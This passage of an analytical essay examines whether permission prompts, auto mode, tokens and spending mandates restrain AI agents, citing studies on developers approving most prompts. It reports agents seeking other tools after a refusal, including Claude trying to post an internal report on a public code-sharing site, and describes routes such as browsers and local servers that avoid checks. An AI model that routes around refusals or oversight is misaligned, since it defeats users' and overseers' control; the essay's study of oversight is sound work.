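Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although an interruption doesn't always mean supervision.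 In 17% of cases, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The same study sampled 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents through Anthropic's programming interface. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and the researchers could not check them by hand for privacy reasons. The researchers also had to judge each call in isolation, so they could not tell whether many small actions added up to something large.

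Newer data give less reason to rely on individual approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts, and nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost any code.

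Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring. During each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

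The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent can work for longer without stopping. Still, the decline over a session fits South's warning about reflexive approval, and other researchers have found similar behaviour.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so awareness alone doesn't seem to prevent it. The sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and does not represent developers in general.

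Better prompts might help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt lacked information they needed. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. In Claude Code, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but people do seem to pay more attention to a plan than to another command in a long series.

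Refusing an agent once may not stop it either. A limit on one tool does little if the agent has another tool with the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it.

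### Agents that never meet the check

An agent can also work where the token rules don't apply, such as through MCP's local servers. An agent with command-line access may be able to do most of what its user can do on that machine, however narrow its tokens are elsewhere. Surveys have also found that many remote MCP servers use static keys or no authentication.

Browsers create a similar gap. If the Lisbon traveller lets an agent click through an airline's site while logged in, the airline may see an ordinary session with the traveller's full powers. The agent has no separate token that the airline could narrow or cancel. The airline can still ask for a new login before a large payment, as it might for anyone. But it can't apply a rule for agents unless it recognises one, which is why Amazon wants agents to identify themselves.

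These routes are attractive partly because they avoid the work of a proper grant. A strict standard could make them more popular. If a calendar company requires five approvals for an agent that uses a token and none for an agent that works in the user's browser, many people will choose the browser.

### Limits that give agents more freedom

Making permission easier to give might also expand what agents do, because people may hand over more work once they can set limits and check the results. AP2, for example, limits what an agent may spend so that the agent can buy things while the user is away. A shop that would refuse an unattended purchase without proof of consent might accept one with a signed mandate. The limit makes each purchase safer, but it could also make unattended purchases far more common.

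Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible. Many also wanted agents to be more reliable, which no permission standard can provide. People who say they would delegate more under certain conditions may not do so once those conditions are met.

Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers to turn off the checks entirely, and Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than those who didn't. Anthropic chose these customers as success stories, and busy programmers may be more likely to turn the feature on, so the 25% doesn't measure auto mode's effect. Still, the accounts suggest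 that people leave agents to work alone for longer when they find the checks tolerable.

But auto mode is one company's software, not a shared standard, and none of these studies compares firms before and after they adopted OAuth-based permissions, mandates or common audit logs. The claim that standards widen autonomy is therefore plausible but largely untested. Standards could also limit autonomy in one way and widen it in another, since a $1,000 spending cap restricts each agent but can make more people willing to use agents.

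### Where the limits bind today

Limits are most effective when someone other than the agent controls what it needs and checks every request. A remote service that requires valid tokens can reject an agent whose token has expired, a bank can decline a card, and an employer can disable an agent's account. Bedrock Agents scored well on runtime enforcement because every call passes through Amazon's own permission check. These controls mostly work inside one company's system or at its edge. They limit what an agent can access more than how long it works or how it combines what it can access.

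Other limits are mostly ineffective in practice. A recommendation to request few scopes has little effect if the server publishes a broad list. Human approval offers weak protection when people approve 97% of requests and miss most of the dangerous ones. Attenuation between companies still depends on trust. Better identification won't fix these weaknesses by itself. Flanagan writes that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it.

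The original argument is stronger on defaults than on standards. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Until then, the usual default had been to ask a person before each action. Anthropic did not need a standards body's approval, and MCP's advice to keep a human in the loop was only a recommendation. The change removed many interruptions but also tightened some limits, because auto mode ignores standing rules that would let an agent run arbitrary code.

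There is the least evidence about the people the payment and identity standards are supposed to protect. Most of the approval data covers programmers, and much of it comes from one company that sells a coding agent. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample. The studies above do not measure how often services refuse a shopping or travel agent's requests, how often a step-up challenge reaches a person, or how often a signed budget stops a payment. Researchers would need all three measurements to learn whether permission standards restrain such agents.
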